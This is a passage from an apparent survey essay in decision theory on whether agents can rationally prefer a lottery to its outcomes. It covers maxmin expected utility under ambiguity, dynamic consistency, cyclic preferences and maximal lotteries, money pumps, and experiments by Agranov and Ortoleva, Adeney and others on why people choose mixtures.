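In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases, maxmin expected utility. The agent has a set M of probability distributions that it takes seriously, and it scores each option by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives:

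V(f) = min over μ in M of E_μ[u(f)].

Here f is an act, which assigns an outcome or a lottery to each way the world might be. The bet on red scores 0.25, because the chance of red might be that low. The bet on black also scores 0.25, because the chance of red might be as high as 0.75.

Now let a fair coin decide which colour to bet on. If the chance of red is p, the chance of winning is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

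whatever p is. The toss scores 0.5, twice as much as either bet, so the agent strictly prefers it to both. A biased coin also helps. If it selects red with probability q, the score is the lower of 0.75 − 0.5q and 0.25 + 0.5q, which is above 0.25 unless q is 0 or 1.

Howard Raiffa used this point in 1961 against Daniel Ellsberg, who had argued that people may reasonably pay to avoid ambiguous bets. Someone who would pay extra to bet on an urn known to be half red can get the same even chance from the unknown urn for free by tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on. Gilboa and Schmeidler in effect accept this calculation, since their uncertainty-aversion axiom requires that, if the agent is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

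As with cautious expected utility, mixing a bet with a sure thing never helps. Mixing two equally good bets helps only if no single distribution is worst for both. Bets on red and on black meet this condition because any distribution that makes red unlikely makes black likely.

The agent still ranks winning for certain above the toss, and it ranks lotteries with known probabilities by expected utility. Independence fails only for acts whose probabilities are unknown. Under ambiguity, the agent therefore strictly prefers a toss to any of the bets the toss selects from, but it never ranks a lottery above all of that lottery's final outcomes.

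### Does the coin come before the draw or after it?

The calculation above treats the coin toss as coming after the draw. Whichever colour is drawn, the agent then has an even chance of winning, so no ambiguity remains. But the agent could instead treat the toss as coming first. Heads then leaves it with a bet on red and tails with a bet on black, each worth 0.25. Their average is also 0.25, so the toss gains nothing.

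The two calculations differ only in where the minimum goes:

- coin after the draw: min over p of [½p + ½(1 − p)] = 0.5
- coin before the draw: ½ × [min over p of p] + ½ × [min over p of (1 − p)] = 0.25

If the coin is tossed after the draw, the agent uses the same value of p to evaluate both outcomes of the toss. If the coin is tossed first, the agent assumes the worst about red after heads and the worst about black after tails, though the urn can't be bad for both colours. The order doesn't change what the agent wins for any combination of coin and ball, so an agent who cares about the order violates a principle much like reduction.

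Many theorists accept that violation. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, go further and argue that an earlier toss can be worse than no toss. In their example, a person who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing can choose one city and bet that it is at least 20°C there. A bet on Athens depends on one unfamiliar temperature. If a coin first selects the city, both temperatures matter, and the person still ends up with an ambiguous bet.

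In their model, the agent can narrow its set of distributions, for instance by thinking harder, but doing so has a cost c(M). A lottery P over acts has the value

U(P) = max over M of { E_P[ min over μ in M of E_μ[u(f)] ] − c(M) }.

Here is an invented example of how this produces an aversion to the toss. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that each city's chance of being warm lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Thinking about a city narrows its range to between 0.4 and 0.6, but lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1. A bet on either Athens or Beijing is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, since the agent has to think about only one city. Before an even toss between the bets, thinking about both cities gives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and thinking about one gives 0.325 − 0.1 = 0.225. The agent does best not to think at all, which gives 0.25. It would therefore pay to have somebody name a city instead of tossing.

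Tossing the coin later is no better here, because both cities' chances might be 0.25 at once. A coin toss can hedge two ambiguous bets only if they offset each other, as bets on red and black do.

Akita and Nakamura motivate the aversion with a puzzle that Machina published in 2009. A box has 50 balls that are red or blue and 50 that are green or purple, in unknown proportions. One bet pays $100 for red, $200 for blue, $100 for green and nothing for purple. Another pays $100 for red or blue, $200 for green and nothing for purple. The second bet is simpler because it depends only on the split between green and purple, whereas the first depends on both splits. Akita and Nakamura report that an experiment found the expected preference for the second bet and the matching preference in a mirror-image pair. They also report that most models of ambiguity are inconsistent with this pattern. The result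 supports the idea that people dislike having more ambiguous events to consider, but it is only indirect evidence about coins because neither bet involves one.

An agent that allows the timing of the toss to matter need not have this aversion. Akita and Nakamura also describe a variant in which the agent adopts the least favourable set of distributions instead of the most favourable, and that agent can like an earlier toss. Suppose it thinks the chance of red lies either between 0.25 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.75, but doesn't know which. Each bet is worth 0.25. If the coin is tossed first, one bet is worth 0.25 and the other 0.5 under either range, so the toss is worth their average, 0.375.

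Under ambiguity, whether the agent strictly prefers the lottery depends on whether it thinks of the toss as coming before or after the ambiguous event. In the standard maxmin calculation, using a later toss to choose between two offsetting bets is strictly better than taking either bet, while using an earlier toss is exactly as good.

### Planning with a set of probabilities

Timing causes a further difficulty when the agent learns something between making a plan and acting on it. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, gives the example of an investor in a company testing a drug, whose performance will be regular, good or bad. She knows the chance of regular performance is 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad. She compares four positions, each paying $10 million if it wins.

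| Position wins if performance is | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Regular or bad | Between 1/3 and 1 | 1/3 |
| Good or bad | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Regular | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Good | Between 0 and 2/3 | 0 |

Under the maxmin rule, she prefers "good or bad" to "regular or bad", and "regular" to "good". Ellsberg described the same pattern in bets on balls drawn from an urn.

Now suppose that the company will announce whether the performance is bad, and that she may then revise her choice. If it is not bad, each of the first two positions is the same bet as one of the last two. A principle called separability requires her to consider only what is still possible, and so to make the same choice in both cases. Dynamic consistency requires her to carry out the plan she judged best at the start. She can't satisfy both, because her original preferences call for different choices in the two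 cases.

Suppose she updates every distribution in her set on the news that the performance is not bad. The chance that it is regular now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance that it is good lies between 0 and 2/3. She therefore wants to bet on regular, although her plan was to hold "good or bad". If she foresees this, she would pay the company not to make the announcement. Without the announcement she would keep a position with a 2/3 chance of winning, but with it she expects to switch, which amounts to holding "regular or bad", and she scores that at 1/3.

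Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found in 2003 which sets of distributions avoid the problem. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, state their condition, called rectangularity, for an agent that will learn which of two events has occurred. The set must have the form

M = {αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂ : α in [a, b], μ₁ in M₁, μ₂ in M₂}.

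Here α is the probability of the first event, and μ₁ and μ₂ are distributions over what might follow each event. Rectangularity means the agent must consider every combination of the three, so it can't rule out a particular μ₁ because of the value of α.

The investor's set fails this test. Her chance of "not bad" and her chance of "regular" given "not bad" each range from 1/3 to 1, but the two always multiply to 1/3. Making the set rectangular lets them vary independently, so the chance of regular performance may be anything from 1/9 to 1. "Good or bad" now scores 0, because regular performance might be certain, while "regular or bad" still scores 1/3. "Regular" scores 1/9 and "good" scores 0. She prefers to bet on regular performance before and after the announcement, so she can keep to her plan, but she has had to disregard the only probability she knew, the 1/3 chance of regular performance.

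Suppose the agent tosses the coin, sees the result and then bets on the urn. A rectangular set lets the chance of red vary separately on heads and on tails, so red could have a chance of 0.25 on heads and 0.75 on tails. An agent that bets on red after heads and black after tails then scores only 0.25, so the toss no longer gives an advantage. The condition allows consistent planning by making the agent calculate as if the coin came before the urn. That seems a strange belief about an ordinary coin, which has no influence on the balls in an urn.

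Savochkin and colleagues quote Marciano Siniscalchi's summary that a model of ambiguity can have at most two of full generality, separability and dynamic consistency. Their own result shows that the difficulty extends beyond the maxmin rule to the smooth ambiguity model, another popular theory, which gives each distribution a weight and averages a concave function of the expected utilities. This model also favours a later toss. If chances of 0.25 and 0.75 for red are equally likely, and the function is the square root, each bet is as good as a 46.7% chance of winning, against 50% for the toss. Savochkin and colleagues consider agents of this kind that will learn which of two events has occurred. They find that, under some technical conditions, consistent planning with separability requires either that there is no ambiguity about which event will occur, that there is none about what follows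 it, or that the concave function has a special exponential form and the beliefs satisfy a further condition like rectangularity.

Hill thinks the conflict rests on a mistake about what the agent is planning for. The argument against the investor assumes that she expects the company to announce whether performance is bad, but she might think it could also say nothing. Her initial choice between "regular or bad" and "good or bad" then has to cover two later situations, one where she learns that performance is not bad and one where she learns nothing. She may prefer "regular or bad" in the first and "good or bad" in the second. Whichever she prefers now, her preference matches one of these later preferences, and Hill counts this as consistent.

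Hill proves that if she expects only that one announcement, consistency, properly stated, requires her set of distributions to be essentially rectangular, so she won't have Ellsberg's preferences. Hill concludes that if she does have them, she must be expecting something else. On this account, she never turns down information that is truly free. She refuses an announcement only if it replaces other information she was expecting.

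This is a good reply for an investor who is unsure what a company will disclose, but it is less satisfying as a general defence. One could ask her what she expects, and she might sincerely describe the single announcement while still having Ellsberg's preferences. The reply also does little to defend the coin toss, because a person who tosses a coin and watches it land knows exactly what she is about to learn. By Hill's result she would then hold rectangular beliefs about it, and the toss would again be worth no more than the bets.

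### Preferences that go round in circles

Under ambiguity, the agent still has a complete and transitive ranking. Cyclic preferences are not transitive, and they seem to offer a different reason to randomise. The traveller described earlier prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, Amsterdam to Bangkok and Bangkok to Cardiff. As in rock-paper-scissors, each option loses to another, so whichever city the traveller chooses, they prefer one of the others.

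People sometimes do have cyclic preferences. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, describes a study by Kenneth May in which 62 students chose between pairs of imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, and all 17 cycles ran in the same direction. May attributed this to the students choosing whichever partner was better on two of the three traits.

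Another simple rule produces cyclic preferences between lotteries even when the agent ranks the outcomes consistently. Suppose an agent prefers whichever of two independent lotteries is more likely to give the larger sum. Lottery A gives $300 for sure, B gives a 45% chance of $400 and otherwise $200, and C gives a 51% chance of $400 and otherwise $100. The agent prefers A to B, because A gives more 55% of the time. It prefers B to C, because B gives more 49% of the time and less 28% of the time. But it prefers C to A, because C gives more 51% of the time.

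Fishburn's theory of skew-symmetric bilinear utility, or SSB utility, allows for such preferences by giving a score to each pair of options instead of to each option. The agent prefers p to q exactly when φ(p, q) is positive. Skew-symmetry means that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q), so the score changes sign when the options change places. Bilinearity means that the score for two lotteries is the average of the scores for their outcomes:

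φ(p, q) = Σₓ Σᵧ p(x)q(y)φ(x, y).

If φ(x, y) is u(x) − u(y), the theory is expected utility theory. If φ is only required to produce a transitive ranking, the theory is weighted utility. Quadratic utility also scores pairs of outcomes, but it uses the scores to evaluate one lottery rather than to compare two.

For the traveller, let every preference have strength 1.

| | Against Cardiff | Against Amsterdam | Against Bangkok |
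|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Amsterdam | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| One-third chance of each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each city loses to another, but the even lottery loses to none of them and, by bilinearity, to no other lottery over the three cities. A lottery that no alternative beats is called a maximal lottery. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, point out that one always exists under SSB utility, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. The theorem applies because φ can serve as the payoffs of a game in which two players each name an option and the loser pays the winner. Since the game is the same for both players, each can randomise in a way that never loses on average, and the probabilities they use give a maximal lottery.

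The probabilities needn't be equal. If the traveller prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam with strength 1, Amsterdam to Bangkok with strength 2 and Bangkok to Cardiff with strength 3, the maximal lottery gives Cardiff a 1/3 chance, Amsterdam 1/2 and Bangkok 1/6. Each city's probability is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two.

### Why a maximal lottery is not a preferred lottery

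The even lottery is unbeaten, but it is not better than any of the cities. It scores exactly zero against each one, so the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and Cardiff, even though Cardiff loses to Bangkok. A short argument shows that no choice of φ could make the lottery better than every city.

By skew-symmetry, φ(p, p) = −φ(p, p), so the score of any lottery against itself is zero. By bilinearity, that score is also the average of the lottery's scores against its own outcomes:

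0 = φ(p, p) = Σₓ p(x)φ(p, x).

If p were strictly preferred to every outcome it might yield, every term with a positive probability would be positive, and their sum could not be zero. A maximal lottery has no negative scores, so for the sum to be zero, every outcome it might yield must score exactly zero. The agent is therefore indifferent between a maximal lottery and each of its possible outcomes.

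The same argument works when the options being mixed are themselves lotteries. In fact, one of Fishburn's axioms directly rules out a preference for mixing. Under this axiom, if p is better than both q and r, then p is better than every mixture of q and r. An agent that preferred a mixture to both of its components would therefore have to prefer that mixture to itself.

A maximal lottery can be strictly better than options it leaves out. Brandl and Brandt, who apply the theory to collective choice, give an example in which 100 delegates vote on four budget proposals. Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. The maximal mixture gives A and B weights of 1/6 each, C 2/3 and D zero. It ties with A, B and C, and it beats D with a score of 65. Here the mixtures are ways of dividing the budget, but the arithmetic is the same for lotteries.

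*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) notes that, in voting, a sure option is a maximal lottery exactly when no other option beats it. An agent thus needs to randomise only if every sure option is beaten by another. Even then, the reason to choose the lottery is that the agent prefers no available alternative to it, which doesn't mean that the agent strictly prefers the lottery to the options it might produce.

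*Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) shows that under SSB utility, no lottery that mixes all of the objects is strictly preferred to every other lottery. The paper also notes that outside SSB utility, preferences based on certain measures of distance can rank such a lottery strictly first. For example, an agent might have an ideal lottery in mind and dislike any departure from it. This agent's preference for mixing comes from the choice of ideal, not from cyclic preferences.

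### Pumping the traveller

The usual objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. Suppose the traveller holds a ticket to Cardiff. The traveller prefers Bangkok to Cardiff, so pays $1 to exchange tickets. The traveller also prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok and Cardiff to Amsterdam, so pays another dollar for the Amsterdam ticket and a third to return to Cardiff. The traveller now has the original ticket and $3 less, and the seller can repeat the trades.

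Fishburn agrees that it is irrational to be a money pump but finds it hard to imagine a sensible person accepting the trades once they understand the scheme. This reply assumes that the traveller looks ahead. Fishburn also accuses the objectors of a lack of imagination, since nothing stops the traveller from choosing among mixtures of the three tickets. Brandl and Brandt develop this point by noting that the pump offers the cities two at a time and never offers the lotteries between them. If all of the lotteries were available from the start, the traveller could take the maximal one and wouldn't be tempted to exchange it for any other option.

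The zero scores limit this protection. Suppose the traveller holds the undrawn even lottery, and the seller offers to exchange it for a ticket to Cardiff and a small gift. The traveller is indifferent between the lottery and Cardiff, so accepts if the gift makes any difference. The seller can then begin the trades above and recover the cost of the gift many times over. Drawing the lottery also exposes the traveller to these trades, because it leaves them with a ticket to one city when they prefer another. A traveller who strictly preferred the lottery to each city would refuse a small enough gift, but SSB utility rules out that preference. The maximal lottery therefore stops the pump only if the traveller also looks ahead or resolves to keep the lottery.

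### Options the agent cannot compare

An agent with incomplete preferences neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Suppose another traveller can't compare Cardiff with Bangkok. They would prefer Cardiff with an extra $50 to Cardiff alone, but might still be unable to compare it with Bangkok. If they were indifferent between the two cities, any improvement to one would make them prefer it.

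Incompleteness doesn't by itself make a toss better than the options. A common model gives the agent several utility functions, and the agent prefers one option to another only if it ranks higher under all of them. The cautious traveller has two functions, one favouring each city. An even toss is better than Cardiff under one and worse under the other, so under this model the traveller can't compare the toss with Cardiff either. The cautious traveller preferred the toss only because of a further rule, which was to judge each option by its lower score. The maxmin agent adds a similar rule to its set of probabilities. If it instead preferred one act to another only when the act was better under every distribution, it couldn't compare the toss with a bet on red, whose chance of winning is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

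*Randomization vs. Selection* (Danan, 2010) shows that an agent can lose money through a chain of decisions if it systematically randomises between options it can't compare, for example by tossing a coin. It can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one of the options. If the agent is merely indifferent between them, it loses nothing by randomising rather than selecting.

A chain of two trades shows how the loss can arise. The traveller has a ticket to Cardiff and $50, and a seller offers a ticket to Bangkok in exchange for both. The traveller can't compare the options, and so tosses a coin. If it comes up Bangkok, the seller then offers to swap that ticket for one to Cardiff, without the $50. The traveller can't compare these either, and tosses again. The traveller has a one-in-four chance of ending up with only the Cardiff ticket, $50 worse off than at the start. If the seller can repeat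 each offer until the traveller accepts it, the loss is almost certain.

Deliberate selection prevents this if the traveller sticks to the selected city. A traveller who selects Cardiff turns down the first offer, and one who selects Bangkok accepts it and turns down the second. If the traveller were instead indifferent between the two cities, the chain would not start, because they would prefer Cardiff with $50 to Bangkok and refuse the first offer without needing a coin.

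The loss in this example comes from tossing the coin again at every choice. A traveller who deliberately picked Bangkok the first time and Cardiff the second would also lose the $50, but one who tossed a coin once, to decide which city to favour from then on, would not. The traveller could also avoid the loss by tossing a coin at each choice but never accepting anything worse than an option already given up. After exchanging Cardiff plus $50 for Bangkok, the traveller would then refuse Cardiff alone. This rule violates separability because it makes the choice depend on past offers as well as on what is still available.

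## Do people actually prefer lotteries to their outcomes?

When experimenters offer people mixtures of two options, most people choose a mixture at least some of the time. It is much less clear whether they do so because they prefer the mixture to both options. They may prefer one of the options but judge with some error, and so occasionally pick the mixture. They may also be unsure of their tastes and choose the mixture to avoid deciding.

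The experiments test theories of mixing as descriptions of behaviour. Kenneth May's students had cyclic preferences, but nobody takes that as proof that such preferences are rational. Experiments give only indirect evidence of whether a preference is reasonable, for instance by showing whether people keep to it once they understand the choice. The economists Agranov and Ortoleva report in *Ranges of Randomization* that most of the mixing in one set of experiments persisted after explicit training.

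The evidence is older than most of the theories. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, traces it to 1951, when Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee found that people accepted a bet more often as its certainty equivalent rose. Drazen Prelec (1990) and Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho (1994) reported violations of betweenness. Recent experiments test explanations of why people mix in cases where those explanations make different predictions.

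| Test | Strict preference for mixing | Noise | Unsure tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question at scattered points | May switch | Switches, mostly when the options are close in value | May switch |
| The same question several times in a row | May switch | Switches only if each look brings fresh errors | May switch |
| A coin toss at a price | Pays if the price is low enough | Seldom pays | May pay to avoid deciding |
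| One's own earlier mixture against one of its parts | Takes the mixture | Leans the same way as before | Avoids the question if possible |

### Asking the same question again

Repeated questions let people create their own mixtures of the options, because experimenters usually pay for only one answer, drawn at random. Someone who answers the same question three times, choosing A twice and B once, gets A with probability 2/3 if one of those three answers is drawn.

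Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2017. Its 80 participants answered ten questions, each a choice between two lotteries, three times with other questions in between. Later they answered seven of the ten three times in a row, and this time the experimenters told them about the repetition. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva 2022) reports that 71% of participants gave different answers to the same question even when the repetitions came in a row. When participants could pay for a coin to choose between the lotteries, 29% did so at least once.

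Repeating the same question several times in a row makes it unlikely that people switched because they had forgotten their earlier answer. It rules out noise only if people judge each pair once and then stick to that judgement. Agranov and Ortoleva thought people did this, because participants took a long time over the first repetition and almost none over the next two, as if carrying out a plan. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025), Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues reply that people also speed up as a question becomes familiar, and that standard models of noisy judgement allow new errors on each repetition.

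Agranov and Ortoleva's other argument against noise was that the difference in expected utility between two lotteries did little to predict switching. Switching depended instead on whether a question was "hard", meaning that neither lottery was clearly better. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that the lotteries in the hard pairs differed in expected value by at most $7.25, while those in the easy pairs differed by $15 to $60. The hard pairs were therefore also the pairs close in value, where noise would predict more switching. Because the experiment had no pairs in between, it could not separate the effect of hardness from that of closeness in value.

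Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker had people choose between lotteries twice, with a random draw to decide which answer counted. Agranov and Ortoleva report that 28% gave different answers, and that in a version with a free coin toss, 53% let the coin decide. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker also studied applications to German universities, where applicants had to submit several rankings at once, only one of which would count. 14% submitted inconsistent rankings even when they had no strategic reason to. People are less likely to be careless about where they will study than about a classroom lottery, but an applicant who couldn't tell which university they preferred might also submit inconsistent rankings.

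Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the 2017 design with new lotteries and 109 students in Rome. The students answered each question four times at scattered points, then three times in a row. They switched at least once on 34.3% of easy pairs and 38.4% of hard ones when the repetitions were scattered, and on 20.4% and 27.1% when they were consecutive. Manghi and colleagues attribute the drop to noise that goes away when people can see the repetition, and interpret most of the remaining switching as deliberate.

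This comparison is flawed because four answers give more opportunities to switch than three. Someone who picks their less favoured lottery a tenth of the time, at random, will switch at least once in about 34% of sets of four answers but only 27% of sets of three. Some of the fall would therefore have happened even if behaviour hadn't changed. The remaining switches could also be noise, if people judge the lotteries afresh each time.

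Manghi and colleagues explain the deliberate part by salience. On their account, a person's attention moves between striking features of the lotteries, such as the chance of the top prize and the chance of getting nothing. When these features favour different lotteries, people occasionally "try" for the top prize. The students did switch more on such pairs, but in the same analysis they also switched more when the expected values were closer, as the noise explanation predicts. And a preference for mixing requires people to care about the overall odds that their answers produce, which someone who occasionally tries for a big prize need not do.

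### Choosing the odds directly

Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by letting people set the odds themselves. In *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) gave 144 students in San Diego a slider for mixing two lotteries over $2, $10 and $30. A pie chart showed the final odds, so the students didn't have to multiply probabilities. Each student used the slider for 79 pairs of lotteries. Of the students, 136 (94.4%) showed some preference for mixing, and only one made choices that fitted expected utility theory.

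An expected utility maximiser can mix between options when indifferent, so Feldman and Rehbeck chose pairs that could reveal mixing that indifference can't explain. An expected utility maximiser's indifference curves in the triangle of lotteries are parallel straight lines, so someone who mixes on lines of two different slopes violates the theory.

The slider results are also a problem for the simplest version of the noise explanation. Someone who maximises expected utility on every occasion, but with a slightly different utility function each time, would still push the slider to one end or the other. To explain settings in the middle, we have to assume that people also use the slider to show how strongly they lean towards a lottery, which is plausible but isn't an error.

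A follow-up experiment by Rehbeck and Stelnicki gives reason to doubt that slider settings show what people prefer. According to Adeney, participants could mix a larger and a smaller sum of money, and more than 70% of the mixtures they created gave the smaller sum some chance. If those settings reflected real preferences, they would show the strong form of the preference for lotteries, with only cash at stake and no fairness or regret to justify it. It seems more likely that many people move a slider to the middle because it is there, or because they think the experimenter wants them to.

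In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva tested how much worse one option has to be before people stop mixing between the two. They gave price lists to 165 students in Irvine and analysed the 148 who avoided dominated choices. Each row of the first list offered an even chance of $20 or nothing against a sure sum, which rose from $0 in the top row to $20 in the bottom row. In each row, participants chose a whole number from 0 to 10 to set the odds of getting each option. An expected utility maximiser might mix in at most one row, where the two options are equally good.

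On this list, 72% of participants mixed in more than one row. On average they did so for guaranteed sums from $5.30 to $11.90, or about nine of the 19 rows. Even when Agranov and Ortoleva counted only rows that gave each option at least a 40% chance, 53% mixed in more than one. Across three lists, 21% of participants never mixed over a range.

Agranov and Ortoleva think noise is unlikely to explain such wide ranges. Errors should be rare when one option is much better, and they should make the numbers jump around, whereas most participants' numbers changed steadily down the list. This is a good argument against random slips in individual rows. But we would also expect steady changes from people who treat the number as a rating of the sure sum's attractiveness. Agranov and Ortoleva allow that participants may have mixed because they couldn't compare the options, and the answers to their final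 questionnaire support that interpretation.

The ranges are also hard to explain under some of the theories. Cautious expected utility rules out a preference for mixing a gamble with a sure sum, yet most participants mixed the two. The theory also links the preference for mixing to the certainty effect, but participants with a stronger certainty effect mixed less, if anything. Among those who mixed over a range, 73% gave the gamble some chance even when the sure sum exceeded its average payout of $10. A risk-averse person would take the sure sum, and participants' choices on ordinary price lists were typically risk-averse.

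### Do people's repeated answers match the odds they choose?

If people vary their answers to a repeated question to build a mixture they like, they should choose the same mixture when someone offers it directly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this with 103 participants in Zurich, who first chose between the lotteries in each of 37 pairs four times, at scattered points. For each pair, they then chose one of five urns, which gave the first lottery a chance of 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. These urns correspond to having chosen the first lottery zero, one, two, three or four times in the repeated questions.

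Participants chose a mixed urn in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. Their four earlier answers had the same proportions as the urn in only 144 of these cases (15%). In 581 of the 945 cases (61%), the participant had chosen the same lottery all four times.

An exact match is a demanding standard, because someone who wanted even odds and imagined a fair coin toss before each answer would split four answers evenly only three times in eight. But if participants had randomised in this way, using the odds of the urns they chose, about 40% of the cases should have matched and only about 25% should have had four identical answers. The results are far from both figures, so most inconsistency in scattered answers is not an attempt to build a preferred mixture. This is weaker evidence about the urns, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when they have an explicit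 option.

They argue that closeness in value explains both kinds of behaviour. They used 20 further questions to estimate each participant's utility function, and found that participants switched answers more, and chose mixed urns more, when the two lotteries had similar expected utilities. This is good evidence for noise in the repeated answers, but weaker evidence that noise explains the urn choices, because an agent that likes mixing should also mix mainly when the options are close. Mixing in a much worse lottery usually loses more value than the mixing adds.

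Their second experiment varied how close the options were. 225 people online could use a free coin toss for the same 37 pairs and for versions in which a "tax" halved every prize, all mixed in random order. Participants tossed the coin in 4.66% of the untaxed choices and 5.48% of the taxed ones. If halving the prizes halves the value of every lottery, including mixtures, it doesn't change which option is best. People with a stable taste for mixing would then toss the coin equally often in both versions, so the increase, though very small, supports the closeness explanation.

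The third experiment put a price on tossing the coin, so indifference alone could not explain why people tossed it. Among 221 online participants, the share who tossed it depended heavily on the price.

| Price of the coin toss | Share of choices in which participants took it |
|---|---|
| Free | 11.9% |
| £0.10 | 5.9% |
| £0.30 | 3.8% |
| £0.50 | 3.8% |

Only 56 of the 221 ever paid for a toss, though the 10p price might deter someone who does prefer mixing but values it at less than 10p. But participants also tossed the coin 5.2% of the time when choosing between a sure 103 points and a sure 98, compared with 6.3% across all pairs. No ranking that respects dominance favours the coin in that case, so many of the other tosses may also have been mistakes or whims.

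Afterwards, 31 participants said they had noticed the repeated questions and had not tried to answer them consistently. Twelve of them described changing their minds, and ten described some kind of hedging. One of those ten said they didn't want too many risky bets among their answers because a random draw would pick the question that counted.

That remark points to a weakness in nearly all of these designs. Experimenters pay for one randomly drawn question so that participants will treat each question as if it were the only one. An agent that satisfies independence will do so, but one that violates independence and accepts reduction may treat the whole session as a single lottery and mix across questions instead of within them. Its answer to a given question then may not show how it ranks the options in that question.

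### Offering people their own mixtures

Adeney tried to separate the explanations by offering people their own mixtures as options. He recruited 900 people online and excluded 224, mostly for failing comprehension questions. In the first round, participants mixed pairs of lotteries. In the second, they chose between a mixture they had made and one of the two lotteries in it, and could again mix the two options.

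Suppose someone gives A a 70% chance and B a 30% chance, and is then asked to divide the chances between that mixture and either A or B alone. If they chose the mixture because they liked it best, they should give it 100% in both cases. If the 70% only shows that they lean towards A, they should lean towards A when the alternative is A, and towards the mixture when the alternative is B. Adeney counted an answer as fitting a strict preference for mixing if it put at least 90% on the earlier mixture, and as fitting noise if it leaned in the direction expected under the second explanation.

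| Version | Fits a strict preference | Fits noise | Fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 14.8% | 75.7% | 20.2% |
| Slider, with a notice that the mixtures would return | 23.7% | 75.7% | 18.4% |
| Ten repeated choices in place of a slider | 11.4% | 78.4% | 19.0% |
| Answers chosen completely at random | 18.2% | 59.6% | 32.3% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because some answers fit both explanations. They also leave out cases in which a participant had put everything on one lottery in the first round, which happened in about half of the slider answers.

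Adeney concludes that noise is the main reason people mix. In two of the three versions, fewer answers fitted a strict preference than if people had answered at random. In the version with the notice, however, 23.7% did, which is significantly above the random rate, so some people may have failed to recognise their own mixtures in the other two.

The test is also harder on a strict preference for mixing than on the other explanation, because an agent that likes mixing loses little by slightly missing its best mixture. Under the earlier product formula, an even mixture of $40 for sure and a 40% chance of $100 scores 0.18. An agent that then put 30% on one of the original options and 70% on the mixture would still score about 0.178, yet Adeney would count this answer against a strict preference.

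By contrast, some answers count as fitting noise automatically. The random baseline of 59.6% works out only if an even split in the first round counts as fitting noise whatever the person does in the second. Even splits make up about 30% of the answers in the first slider version. Without them, about 65% of answers fit noise, compared with 55% of random answers. That is much less impressive than the 75.7% that fit when even splits are included.

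But the even splits also provide some of the best evidence against a strict preference. Someone who liked an even mixture best should have chosen it again, but only about 12% of these answers repeated it, compared with the 18% expected from random choice. Adeney's results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that most people who mix prefer the mixture, and weaker evidence that they mix because of noise.

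### Being unsure, and being fair

To detect people who were unsure of their tastes, Adeney let participants skip any question and receive an undisclosed mixture chosen by the computer. They skipped only 8.7% of first-round questions in the first slider version. Someone who can't compare A with B should also struggle to compare A with a mixture of the two, so people who skipped a question should also skip its follow-up. They skipped the follow-up 24% of the time, compared with about 6% for people who had answered the original question.

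This is some evidence that people are unsure of their tastes, but it probably understates how unsure they are. As Adeney acknowledges, people tend to prefer answering a question to skipping it, and someone who dislikes ambiguity has a reason to avoid an undisclosed mixture. It also matters whether choosing costs anything. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe an experiment by Shi and co-authors in which the random draw was free, choosing for oneself cost a little, and 77.7% of people took the draw at least once. Someone who strictly prefers mixing would take the draw, but so would anyone who was indifferent or couldn't decide.

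Ambiguity doesn't obviously explain the results either. Agranov and Ortoleva report that when Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl let people choose among a bet with known odds, an ambiguous bet and an even toss between the two, about half chose the toss. An agent that follows the maxmin rule would never strictly prefer the toss, because it treats a bet with known odds like a certain payoff, and mixing an ambiguous bet with a certain payoff doesn't hedge against the ambiguity.

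The results look different when the options affect other people. Alvaro Sandroni, Sandra Ludwig and Philipp Kircher let people choose either €7.50 for themselves or €5 each for themselves and another person, or toss a coin to decide. Agranov and Ortoleva report that about a third chose to randomise. When the options were money and a mug, both for the participant, only 6% did. In an experiment by Bin Miao and Songfa Zhong, about half of the participants chose a mixture of two ways of dividing money between people. These participants were mixing sure outcomes, as Machina's mother does, and the gap between a third and 6% suggests that concern for other people was part of the reason. But people can also toss a coin to avoid choosing between being selfish and being generous, and these figures don't show how many did so for that reason.

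## How can an agent that likes mixing be led into a loss?

Critics argue that a preference for mixing is irrational, however rare it is, because somebody could use it to take the agent's money. Cyclic preferences exposed the traveller to a money pump, but an agent that likes mixing may have a transitive ranking, so a seller has to exploit what happens when the coin lands. At that point the agent no longer has the mixture it ranked highest and is left with one of the options it ranked lower.

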